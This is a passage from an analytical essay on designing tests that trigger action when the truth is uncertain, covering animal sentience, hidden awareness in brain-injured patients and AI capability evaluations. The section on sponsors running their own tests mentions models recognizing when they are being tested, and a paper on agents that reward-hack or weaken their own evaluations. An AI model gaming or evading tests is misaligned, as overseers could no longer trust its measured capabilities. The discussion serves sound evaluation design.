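Other researchers look at how a system is built. On one theory of consciousness, for example, the brain has a "global workspace", which takes in limited information and makes it available to many specialized processes at once. A system doesn't acquire such a structure just by talking about it, so this evidence is harder to fake. But it is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and scientists disagree about the theories. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch says we don't understand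 consciousness well enough to confidently declare it absent. Engineers could also add or remove a workspace once a law depended on it. A company that wanted to avoid welfare duties might choose a design that lacked the listed features but worked just as well.

### Sponsors who run their own tests

When the test is of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, the sponsor can lower the score just by putting less effort into *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a web page that records changes to the policy, includes the company's October 2024 review of the policy's first year. Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which evaluators let the model try several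 times and count the best attempt.

Such omissions can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. If a model completes a task in 20 percent of attempts, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent.

A policy with a 50 percent threshold would treat the model as safe after one attempt and dangerous after ten. The ten-attempt figure is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize a success.

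Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and it deserves credit for reporting the gap. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted a low score. But skipping a technique usually lowers the score, and a low score suits the company best, so even honest carelessness can bias the results in its favor. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a well-designed evaluation as one that a model can't tell from real use.

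*Contamination* has the opposite effect. It occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, so the model can reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. Suppose a model has memorized the solutions to 30 of a benchmark's 50 problems and can solve 40 percent of the rest. It scores 38 out of 50, or 76 percent, but would solve only 40 percent of new problems.

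OpenAI suspected contamination when Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking benchmark, so it wrote the newer test of 20 flaws. Newer problems help because their solutions weren't published when the model was trained. But a test with only 20 problems is poor at measuring small differences. If a model solves 14 of them, the 95 percent range for its true success rate runs from roughly 50 to 90 percent. The problems also become less useful over time, since later models may be trained on them.

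OpenAI had a commercial reason to hope for a low score on the new test, which makes its conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold more credible. If Astra had scored low, OpenAI would still have had the power to choose the problems, and outsiders would have had to trust that it hadn't chosen harder ones. OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra's new safeguards were good enough for release.

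In court, two sides with opposite interests can each hire an expert. *Analyzing the Successful Incompetent to Be Executed Cases in the United States* examined prisoners whom courts had found too mentally ill to execute. In six of the 21 cases with information about feigning, at least one expert, generally one hired by the prosecution, had raised the possibility that the prisoner was feigning. This doesn't prove that the experts were biased, because a defense lawyer wouldn't ask an expert to look for feigning, but a judge who heard only one side's expert might never learn that feigning was in question. When a company evaluates its own model, no one arguing the other side has a comparable right to run tests.

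### Institutions that would rather not act

An institution can avoid its own rule without changing any result. It can test late, test only some cases, or alter the threshold. The loss formula helps explain why it might want to. Suppose a needless safeguard costs 1 and a missing one costs 19, so that the right threshold is a 5 percent probability of danger. If the company pays the whole cost of the safeguard but would bear only a tenth of the harm from an attack, its own loss from a missing safeguard is 1.9. The threshold that suits the company is then

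1 / (1 + 1.9) ≈ 34 percent.

Its managers don't have to be dishonest to find a 20 percent risk unconvincing.

Anthropic's 2024 review shows how hard it can be to judge such a change from outside. The company's policy had required evaluations every three months, and the latest had finished three days late. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the delay had allowed better elicitation and that rushed tests would be worse. That reason is sensible, but a company that wanted to test less often might give the same one, and a longer interval leaves more time for a model to improve unnoticed. The three-day delay did no obvious harm, but the same company had missed the deadline, judged the lapse minor and rewritten the requirement.

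Anthropic has since given other people more power to object. In March 2026 it published a policy that gave employees more ways to report possible violations and let them raise questions informally. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers for its risk reports, so the company still selects the reviewers but can no longer appoint them alone.

### Better tests and different testers

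*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two situations in the evaluation of AI agents. In the first, the agent puts its effort into whatever the test measures and neglects the rest, and the evaluator can respond by measuring more. In the second, the agent is capable enough to weaken the evaluation itself. The paper offers only conjectures about the second situation, but the distinction also applies to people and companies. A company that can postpone its test, choose the questions and revise the threshold can weaken the test itself, whereas a defendant who answers questions wrongly is still taking a test that someone else controls.

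Better tests can deal with much of the first kind of distortion. An examiner who doesn't know the answer can't cue a horse with it. New problems remove contamination, a written standard for elicitation stops evaluators from skipping techniques, and a score far below chance exposes some fakers. As long as the company and the examiner want the right answer, neither has to be replaced.

A company that gains from the result can use even a better test selectively, so someone else has to decide when to test, which results to publish and whether the threshold has been met. Hiring an outside tester isn't enough if the company can choose among several. Suppose each tester has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A company that quietly asks five of them has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one clearance to publish. Outside testing is a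 much better safeguard if the company can't pick the tester or hide the report.

Using an independent examiner would not solve the gaming problem, though. An examiner who asks a chatbot whether it is in pain will get much the same answer as its developer would, and will be no better able to interpret it. To learn more, the examiner would have to control the model's training data or find evidence other than its answers.

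## Can error rates be known when nothing reveals the truth?

Even an honest and careful independent examiner may not know how often a test is wrong. Researchers normally measure a test's errors by comparing its results with the truth, as when they check a breath machine against blood samples. They have nothing to check a crab's behavior against. Anyone who sets a threshold by weighing how harmful each kind of error would be also needs the error rates. Researchers can still learn something about these rates if they make assumptions.

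### Brain scans of patients who don't respond

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after an injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts that her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Doctors call this *cognitive motor dissociation*, meaning that a patient's brain responds to a request to move even though she does nothing.

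Researchers can use scans like this as a second measure to estimate how many patients the bedside examination misses. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with brain injuries at six centers. Each patient had a bedside examination and at least one of two brain tests. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, and electroencephalography (EEG) records its electrical activity.

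Of the 241 patients who didn't follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) responded on a brain test. But of the 112 who did follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38 percent) responded. The brain tests therefore missed more than 60 percent of the patients known to follow commands.

The second figure can be used to correct the first. Let s be the share of patients able to follow commands whom the brain tests detect, α the tests' false positive rate, and p the true share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands. Then

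observed rate = s × p + α × (1 − p), so p = (observed rate − α) / (s − α).

If the brain tests never flag anyone wrongly, α is 0 and

p = (60/241) / (43/112) ≈ 65 percent.

On this estimate, about 156 of the 241 unresponsive patients (65 percent) could follow commands, although the tests detected only 60. In samples of this size, chance variation alone would allow a share anywhere from about 47 to 89 percent.

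The correction assumes that the brain tests work equally well in both groups. They may work worse in unresponsive patients, whose injuries may be more severe. If the tests detect only 30 percent of those who can follow commands, the true share would be 83 percent. But some of these patients may think clearly and just be unable to move, which would make them more like healthy volunteers, 70 to 100 percent of whom respond. With a detection rate of 70 percent, the true share would be about 36 percent.

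The estimate also assumes no false positives. The researchers used strict statistical cut-offs to keep these rare, and accepted that they would miss more patients. If the tests still wrongly flagged 10 percent of patients, the estimate would fall from 65 to 52 percent. If they wrongly flagged 25 percent, false positives could explain the entire result.

The estimate also varies with the tests patients had. It is about 60 percent for those who had only EEG and 78 percent for those who had both tests. The two groups may really have differed, or the correction may be unreliable. The share of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2 percent at one center to 45 percent at another, and the centers recruited and tested patients differently.

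A patient can be conscious without following commands. Of the 241 patients, 101 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The bedside examination classed the other 140 as unconscious, but 28 of them (20 percent) responded on a brain test. A patient who is aware but no longer understands speech would fail both the bedside examination and the brain tests.

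Doctors can also wait to see who recovers. *Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following* reports that 16 of 104 unresponsive patients showed an EEG response, and that these 16 had better long-term outcomes than the rest. This suggests the test detects something real, but it doesn't prove the patients were aware at the time, because people with milder injuries might be more likely both to respond and to recover. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* adds a third measure, deliberate facial movements too small for a doctor to notice.

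A clinical review, *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury*, puts the share of patients with hidden awareness at 15 to 25 percent. That is roughly the share researchers detect, with no correction for patients the tests miss. According to *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, European guidelines weakly recommend considering these brain tests as part of a wider assessment, and American guidelines allow them when bedside findings are ambiguous. British guidance from 2020 called for more research before routine use.

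### Combining several imperfect tests

Bodien and colleagues could estimate how many patients the brain tests miss because they had a group of people who plainly followed commands. For some questions no such group exists. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that researchers can sometimes still estimate the error rates of two tests from how often the tests agree. The general method is called *latent class estimation* because it treats the truth as a hidden (latent) division of cases into classes.

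Suppose doctors give two tests for some hidden condition to the patients on two wards, with these results:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 13.6% | 38.8% |
| Only the first positive | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Only the second positive | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Neither positive | 65.6% | 34.8% |

Each column adds up to 100 percent, so it contains three independent figures, and the table contains six. There are also six unknowns: how common the condition is on each ward, how often each test detects it, and how often each test wrongly flags a healthy patient. Doctors can solve the equations for these unknowns without finding out which patients are really ill. The solution is that 20 percent of patients on ward A and 60 percent on ward B have the condition, and that each test detects 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients. A mirror-image solution, in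 which a positive result is a sign of health, also fits, but doctors can rule it out if they know that the tests are better than guessing.

The calculation works only if the condition is more common on one ward than on the other, each test has the same error rates on both wards, and the two tests make their mistakes independently. If the second test were just a copy of the first, both would be positive for 24 percent of patients on ward A and 52 percent on ward B, and they would never disagree. The equations would then have a different solution, in which both tests are perfect and the condition affects those same percentages of patients. This solution fits the data exactly, and because there are six unknowns and only six figures, no data are left to reveal the mistake.

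Tests of sentience are likely to share errors. A chatbot's description of its pain and its choices in a game about pain may both come from the same human writing, so their agreement would make each look more accurate than it is. Animals don't learn from human writing, but testing them raises a different problem. If some groups met most of the British review's eight criteria and others met few, the method would find two classes. Researchers couldn't tell from this whether the animals in the first class were sentient or just had more complex nervous systems.

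The brain tests have the opposite problem. fMRI and EEG hardly agreed, with a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.04. Even two weak tests should agree more than that. If half the patients could follow commands, and each test independently detected 40 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, kappa would be about 0.18. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the tests measure different things. In either case, a calculation that assumes one fixed fact behind both results would be unreliable.

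### Checking a test where the answer should be no

Researchers can also try a test on cases where they are confident that the underlying fact is absent, so any positive result must be false. For covert awareness, they can run the EEG analysis on recordings from patients who received no command and so could not have followed one. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* applies this "ghost response check" to published methods and counts how often each one gave a positive result for such patients. This directly estimates each method's α in the kind of patient doctors want to assess.

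For sentience, the known negatives are less certain. Mason and Lavery reviewed subjects they assume feel nothing, such as plants, rats without a cerebrum and unconscious people, but they admit that this assumption is open to challenge. For instance, a person who wakes from an anesthetic remembering nothing may have felt something and forgotten it.

These subjects show several of the responses that the eight criteria treat as signs of sentience:

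- The anesthetic lidocaine weakens the reaction of a mimosa plant's leaves to a lit match.
- Rats without a cerebrum lick or bite the site of an injury.
- Cats without one can learn that one tone predicts a shock and another doesn't.
- Rats whose spinal cords have been cut can learn to hold up a hind leg to avoid shocks to the foot.

Even an animal's preference for a place where it received a painkiller may reflect a simple kind of learning that doesn't require awareness, though Birch and colleagues consider that preference especially strong evidence. Mason and Lavery conclude that a skeptic could accept that a fish shows all of these responses and still think it "no more sentient than a potato".

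Other abilities make better tests. People with blindsight can shape their hand to grasp an object they report not seeing, but not if they have to wait two seconds before reaching for it. Rats without a cerebrum failed to learn to climb onto a platform to get out of water. Mason and Lavery therefore have more confidence in tests of working memory and of learning entirely new actions. They also favor training animals to report their internal states. In one experiment, rats learned to press a particular lever when a drug made them anxious, and later pressed the same lever after seeing a cat.

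One plant that passes a test shows that the false positive rate isn't zero, but not how high it is. Mimosas and injured rats aren't a representative sample of animals that feel nothing, so nobody can use them to calculate how many such animals would pass. Mason and Lavery argue that indicators equally consistent with awareness and unawareness have little or no value, however many of them an animal shows. That is true if each indicator has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. But five independent indicators with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply the odds of sentience by about 2.5, raising a 10 percent probability to about 22 percent.

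Known negatives can also help researchers improve a criterion. The rats without a cerebrum went back to grooming as soon as the painful stimulus stopped and didn't keep licking the wound. A criterion that required an animal to keep tending a wound would exclude them.

Mason and Lavery aren't convinced that fish feel pain, but as a precaution they treat them as though they do.

### Watching people use AI in a laboratory

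Researchers can get closer to the underlying fact about an AI model by watching volunteers use it for safe laboratory work that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

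Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial itself had a high error rate. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

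AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Written tests may therefore overstate how much AI helps people at a laboratory bench. But the laboratory trial may understate what people could do with more practice, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

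Even a good laboratory trial measures only one part of the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of one such trial. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They also estimated the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning how few had succeeded, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of that risk only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

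The results also go out of date. According to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's researchers, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Anthropic had run into the same problem with the trial it supported. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI models. The 2025 models had made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might find that AI helps more.

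An old trial that finds danger is still useful, because a more capable model will probably help people at least as much. But if the trial finds little effect, a company can rely on that result only for models no more capable than the ones tested.

The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. This would work only if companies could strengthen a model's safeguards after releasing it, which they can't do once they have published its weights. Another approach is to test people before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that set its threshold first, then used 527 teams of nonexperts to compare an unreleased model with existing tools such as the internet. A company can act on such a result before releasing the model, but written plans are weaker evidence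 of what people could do than laboratory work is.

### How much a decision rule needs to know

Under the cost formula, an institution only needs to know whether the probability of the underlying fact is above or below its threshold, so rough bounds on the error rates may be enough.

Suppose the brain tests detect 38 to 70 percent of the unresponsive patients who can follow commands, and wrongly flag up to 10 percent of the others. Then about 10 to 53 percent of the patients who tested negative can follow commands. If a hospital thinks a 5 percent chance that a patient can follow commands is enough to justify explaining each procedure aloud and treating possible pain, it should do so for all the patients who tested negative, and more precise error rates wouldn't change its decision. But if it would offer an expensive rehabilitation program only when the chance is at least 30 percent, it needs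 to know whether the true figure is that high.

Similarly, a company might require new safeguards if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. The range that Hong and colleagues found would be enough to conclude that the models of mid-2025 fell short of that threshold. If the threshold were a 1.5-fold increase, the trial would not settle whether the models had reached it.

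A hospital can sometimes choose between two EEG analyses by knowing only how they rank. If one wrongly flags fewer patients who received no command and detects more patients who can follow commands, the hospital should prefer it, however harmful each kind of error is. If it does better on one count but worse on the other, the hospital has to know by how much, and must also consider how harmful each kind of error is and how many of its patients are likely to be aware.

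Ranking the two errors by how bad they are only partly determines the threshold. A government that thinks neglecting a sentient animal is worse than protecting an insentient one should set its threshold below 50 percent, and so should protect an animal that is as likely as not to be sentient. For an animal with a 10 percent chance of being sentient, it also has to decide how much worse neglect would be, which it cannot learn from any experiment on the animal.

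## How to design a test whose purpose is to trigger action

People who design a test to trigger action should begin with the action. Someone must decide how much worse it is to neglect an animal that feels pain than to protect one that doesn't, because no experiment on a crab can show this. The answer depends on what the institution will do with the result, so a ban on live boiling and a ban on crab fishing call for different answers.

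### Start with the action

The threshold for acting is F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. Neither loss has a value until someone specifies the action, so there is no single right threshold for deciding whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. But the threshold for deciding whether nurses should give her pain relief before clearing her airway is very low.

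*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes a patient who needed someone to ask that question. Inflammation in her brain and spinal cord left Kate Bainbridge unresponsive for about five months when she was 26. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. Once she could use a keyboard, she reported that the suction through her mouth had been terrifying and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

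Birch proposes that clinicians respond to signs of pain in any patient with a disorder of consciousness as they would in a conscious patient. A hospital that does this does not need to test for consciousness before giving pain relief. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that the hospital doesn't need a special precautionary principle either, because even a small chance of such suffering outweighs the drawbacks of sedation. The same hospital may want much better evidence before it pays for a year of rehabilitation, so it should set a separate threshold for that decision.

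The bar should be lower for actions that take few resources and for actions the institution can undo. Suppose protecting an animal needlessly is a loss of 10 units a year, and failing to protect one that suffers is a loss of 380 units. If the government can repeal the measure when better evidence arrives in two years, a false positive is a loss of 20 units and the bar is 20/(20 + 380), or 5 percent. If the measure would stay in place for 20 years, a false positive is a loss of 200 units and the bar is 200/(200 + 380), or about 34 percent. Misses can be irreversible too. A company that has published a model's weights can't add safeguards to them later, which is a reason to set a low bar for delaying publication.

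### Ruling out and ruling in

Some tests rarely miss a case, so a negative result comes close to ruling out the underlying fact. Others rarely give false positives, so a positive result is strong evidence that the fact is present. Few tests do both well, so designers have to choose based on which error does more harm.

Take an institution with 200 cases, in 20 of which the fact is present. It starts with a quick screen that detects 95 percent of those 20 and correctly clears 60 percent of the other 180. The screen flags 19 true cases and 72 false ones. A slower second test detects 80 percent of true cases and clears 95 percent of the rest, and the institution can afford it only for the 91 cases that the screen has flagged. If the two tests make their errors independently, the institution can expect these results:

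| | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the screen alone | 180 × 0.4 = 72 | 20 × 0.05 = 1 |
| Act only if both tests flag the case | 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 | 20 − (19 × 0.8) = 4.8 |

Let a false positive cost 1 and a miss cost M. The two rules cost the same when

72 + M = 3.6 + 4.8M, which gives M = 68.4 / 3.8 = 18.

If a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false positive, the institution should act on the screen alone. Below that ratio, it should wait for the second test. The two rules differ only in the 72.2 cases that the screen flags and the second test clears. The fact is present in 3.8 of these, or about 5.3 percent, which is the threshold for acting when the ratio is 18.

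The break-even ratio of 18 depends on how common the fact is in this group of cases, as well as on the tests. If the fact were present in only 2 of the 200 cases, the same tests would give a break-even ratio of 198. A hospital that copies another hospital's rule without checking how common the condition is among its own patients could therefore act far too often. The ratio also depends on the institution's budget. An institution that could give everyone the second test could act on that test alone, with 9 false positives and 4 misses. If each miss counts as 18 false positives, these errors total 81, compared with 90 for either rule in the table.

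The institution can act usefully in the cases in between by setting a separate threshold for a milder action. Suppose that a needless full response causes a loss of 10 and a miss causes a loss of 100. At this ratio, the institution should require both tests before giving the full response, for a total loss of 516. Now add a mild measure that causes a loss of 1 when it isn't needed and prevents half the harm when it is. Using it in the 72.2 doubtful cases adds a loss of 68.4 and prevents a loss of 190, so the total falls to about 394.

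### Unclear results, missing results and who must prove what

If a test's designers specify only what happens when a result is clearly above or below the threshold, people will have to decide how to handle unclear results later, when everyone knows who stands to lose. An unclear result then favors whoever benefits from the existing arrangement, which gives them a reason to keep the testing poor. Anthropic's old rule covered unclear results by requiring safeguards.

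The rules for a test should also say what to do when there is no result. Birch calls a system an *investigation priority* if the evidence is too thin to guide precautions, more research could plausibly change that, and human activity affects the system in ways that might matter. His examples include spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematode worms. He thinks the right response is urgent research, because nobody can tell which precautions would help. He would also require companies to get a license before farming such animals where no welfare rules exist. They would have to sign a code of good practice and, where necessary, fund the research behind it. Insect farmers would then benefit less from the lack of research on larvae.

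Several weak results can also add up. Rachael Brown, a philosopher who commented on Birch's 2017 rule, objected that it ignores multiple lines of evidence that all point toward sentience if none is statistically significant by itself. A designer can avoid this problem by stating how to combine weak results, though people may then argue about whether the results are independent.

The rule must also assign the burden of proof. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong contrast Birch's approach with one they find in John Stuart Mill. Birch puts the burden on people whose actions might hurt a possibly sentient being. Mill in effect puts it on people who want to restrict liberty, because otherwise a majority could forbid a minority's worship by calling it harmful. An appeal to caution doesn't settle who should bear the burden, because each approach guards against a different error. The designer has to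 compare the two errors for each action, and an institution may reasonably place the burden differently for a rule on stunning animals than for a fishery closure.

The party with the burden also needs a way to meet it. Birch rejects "we can't rule it out" as sufficient reason for precautions against suffering, because we understand sentience so poorly that we couldn't rule anything out. AI companies can use that standard for dangerous capabilities only while some models still fail the capability tests and can therefore be ruled out. Where a test could meet the burden, it makes sense to place the burden on whoever can run the test most easily. A developer can test its own model far more easily than the public can, but the owner of a small fishing boat has no laboratory in which to run tests.

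### Testers, appeals and review dates

Whoever gains from a result should not control the test, because they could choose a lenient tester or withhold the report. Companies could instead pay into a common fund from which a regulator hires testers. The rule should also specify when the tester must report and to whom, because a company that sees the result first can ask for changes.

Even a test designed in good faith will flag some cases wrongly. In the example, 3.6 of the 18.8 cases that both tests flag are false positives, or about 19 percent. If the institution acts on the screen alone, the share is 79 percent. Appeals therefore matter most where the threshold for action is low. They should allow a different kind of evidence, since repeating the original test may only repeat its errors. For example, a man with an IQ score near 70 could present evidence of how he manages his daily life.

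Appeals can bias a rule if only one side can bring them. A company can contest a safeguard it doesn't want, but people endangered by a missing safeguard may never hear about the test, and an animal such as a crab can't appeal at all. If only flagged cases reach an appeal, officials will correct false positives but not false negatives. To balance this, an animal welfare group or an outside researcher could have the right to challenge a decision not to act.

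The test needs a review date because evidence goes out of date, and evidence about AI models does so much faster than evidence about crabs. Birch wants decisions about precautions to be reviewed at regular intervals and whenever significant new evidence appears. Without a fixed interval, a government could avoid a review indefinitely by denying that any new evidence was significant.

### Wording the finding

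The published decision should state how officials will treat the being and for what purpose. A minister who doubts that lobsters feel anything can still defend the statement "Inspectors must treat lobsters as able to feel pain when they enforce the rules on slaughter." Publishing "Lobsters feel pain" instead would commit the minister to a scientific claim, which anyone may then apply to fishing, research or home cooking.

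Birch limited his 2017 rule to animal protection law. The 2021 review had a similar limit, but ministers and journalists later left it out. Printing the threshold, the evidence and the review date beside the finding would help readers see what kind of statement it is.

Negative findings need the same care. If nobody has studied an animal, it should be described as "below the threshold for this measure", because calling it "not sentient" would be inaccurate.

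### Choosing a response after the trigger

A test can trigger action without determining which action to take. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch uses a low threshold to start a discussion about precautions and leaves the choice of precautions to a second stage. A system is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions against them. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends asking whether something is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

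Birch judges whether sentience is a "realistic possibility" by the state of the science. He describes five families of theory, from those that limit sentience to primates to those that require only a brain mechanism with the functions of the vertebrate midbrain. Scientists disagree about which is right, but he thinks they can agree to take all five seriously when they advise on policy. He therefore counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as candidates, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, crabs and lobsters. He classes penaeid shrimps only as an investigation priority, although in 2021 he and his colleagues wanted British law to cover them.

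Birch gives no probability for the threshold. British officials use a scale on which "realistic possibility" applies only to chances of at least 40 percent, and he thinks that is too demanding.

If a being is a candidate, people who put it at risk of suffering must consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch proposes four tests, which he calls PARC:

- *Permissibility in principle*: the measure must be compatible with absolute human rights and must not depart too far from shared moral values.
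- *Adequacy*: it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as much as any permissible option would.
- *Reasonable necessity*: it must not impose costs beyond those reasonably needed for adequacy.
- *Consistency*: it must fit with how society treats comparable risks, or there must be a good reason for the difference.

The practice of boiling lobsters in restaurants shows how the tests might work. A law that punished chefs for boiling lobsters before it passed would fail the first test, because freedom from retroactive criminal law is an absolute right. An advisory leaflet would probably fail the second if most kitchens ignored it. A ban on selling lobster would fail the third if stunning lobsters before boiling them reduced the risk enough. A stunning requirement could pass all four, including the fourth, since few people would accept boiling chickens alive.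 Birch thinks a ban on boiling animals alive without stunning is proportionate.

These tests can give a different result from the cost formula. In the shrimp example, the chance of sentience is 6 percent, handling rules would prevent half of the possible harm, and stunning would prevent another 400 units. If people decide that halving the risk is enough, stunning goes beyond what is necessary. By the formula, stunning is worth doing because it prevents an expected 24 units of harm at a cost of 12. The result of these tests depends almost entirely on the level of risk that people accept.

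### Who decides what is proportionate?

Birch would give that decision to *citizens' panels*, groups of at least 150 people selected at random to resemble the population. Before a panel meets, the organizers publish a shortlist of options, and affected groups can add feasible ones. The panel can recruit extra members to speak for small minorities, for patients who can't take part, or for animals. It hears from experts, splits into groups of 10 to 25 to discuss each PARC test, and votes. Experts estimate how far each option would reduce the risk and how confident they are, while the citizens decide how much risk is acceptable and which costs are justified. Elected politicians can then adopt, amend or reject the recommendation.

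The purpose is to avoid what Birch calls the "tyranny of expert values". In March 2020 British scientific advisers urged the government to close schools because of COVID-19. Their advice included the judgment that protecting vulnerable people and hospitals justified the harm to children. Birch thinks a small group of scientists should not have had to make that judgment for everyone, though he doesn't claim it was wrong.

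Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that the panels would work. In a panel of 150, few members could speak and reply to each other, and whoever chose the shortlist would have great influence. Members would have to study for a long time to understand the science, and a new panel would have to meet for every policy and every important discovery. Birch partly answers the first three objections. The small groups give people time to talk, outsiders can add to the shortlist, and citizens don't have to settle scientific disputes. He has less of an answer to the number of panels needed.

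More fundamentally, the critics complain that Birch hasn't explained proportionality. A human panel would never agree to demolish London to prevent the deaths of insects there, but nothing in his principles shows why it shouldn't. The complaint is fair, though Birch describes his proposal as a procedure and doesn't claim to derive the right answer. The panel has to compare the losses itself, since no experiment does this, and it will probably favor humans.

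Other critics think values enter earlier than Birch allows. In *Sentience and society*, Wandrey and Halina argue that he doesn't account well enough for the values within the science. Experts alone decide which beings are candidates, so a panel may never discuss an animal they have left out. Farhan Lakhany (2026), in *Walking the Tightrope*, raises a related dilemma about the view that every living thing is conscious. If Birch takes that view seriously, every plant becomes a candidate and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to do, but if he excludes it for lack of scientific evidence, he takes a side in a dispute he wanted to stay out of. Birch could still exclude it, since a government deciding about lobsters can't stay neutral on everything, but he would then have to give up some of the claim to consensus.

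Principles acceptable to nearly everyone may also offer animals only minimal protection, as John Adenitire (2026) warns in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*. In *The varieties of precaution*, Tomasz Żuradzki (2026) calls for a separate justification in each domain for treating a missed case as the worse error. The consequences of a wrong decision about an unconscious patient differ greatly from those of a wrong decision about flies, so his request fits the case for setting a separate threshold for each action.

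### Triggers and graded protection for AI

A company that updates its software every month can't wait for a citizens' panel each time. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) instead attaches duties to the evidence. It scores an AI system on five dimensions: whether it has any experience, whether its experience can feel good or bad, whether it is aware of its own states, whether it has a continuing self with memories, and whether it pursues its own goals. Each dimension has three thresholds, each of which triggers new duties. For memory, once a system reaches the first threshold, its developer should consider continuity when updating it. At the second, the developer should preserve memories where feasible, and at the third, the system gets strong protection against erasure.

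Between thresholds, the weight given to the system's welfare is meant to rise with the evidence. This would reduce the sudden jumps that critics of thresholds dislike, and developers would still know when a new kind of duty begins. But Mikeda gives no formula for the weights, so for now only the thresholds are definite enough to apply.

There are two ways to combine the dimensions. One assumes that they build on each other, so strong goal pursuit counts for little without evidence of experience. The other counts how many dimensions reach each threshold. A system is at Stage 1 if one or two dimensions reach the first threshold, and at Stage 2 if three reach the first threshold or one reaches the second.

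Mikeda tries the scheme on two products. Replika, a companion chatbot, reaches only Stage 1 because its makers designed it to seem emotional and its architecture shows no credible sign of feeling. OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer, remembers past sessions, tracks its own failures and plans toward goals. Mikeda also places it at Stage 1, with goal pursuit close to the second threshold. But a dimension close to the second threshold has presumably passed the first, which would bring the number of dimensions past the first threshold to three, enough for Stage 2. This discrepancy matters because the scheme is meant to tell a developer which duties apply. A rule that its own designer can apply in two ways should be tried by several independent assessors before anyone relies on it.

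The comparison of the products does yield a useful principle. Evidence counts for more when nobody designed the system to produce it.

Mikeda also points out that any rule that assesses updates one at a time can miss their combined effect. A developer might add lasting memory in March, emotional adaptation in June and independent goals in September. No single update would cross a threshold, but the three together might. Developers should therefore keep a running profile of each system and compare it with the last full assessment. Mikeda admits that the thresholds are provisional, that companies often keep the necessary details secret, and that nobody has defined how to enforce the duties.

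### Where the recommendations conflict

An institution fixes its rule in advance so that nobody can change the accepted level of risk after seeing a result, but it also reviews the rule because the evidence changes. These aims conflict whenever a review comes soon after an unwelcome result, as it often does in AI. The institution can reduce the conflict by revising the tests more freely than the accepted level of risk. For example, it can replace a biology test that every model passes but keep the accepted level of risk the same until the scheduled review. Any change to that level should apply only to later cases and be approved by someone who does not benefit from it.

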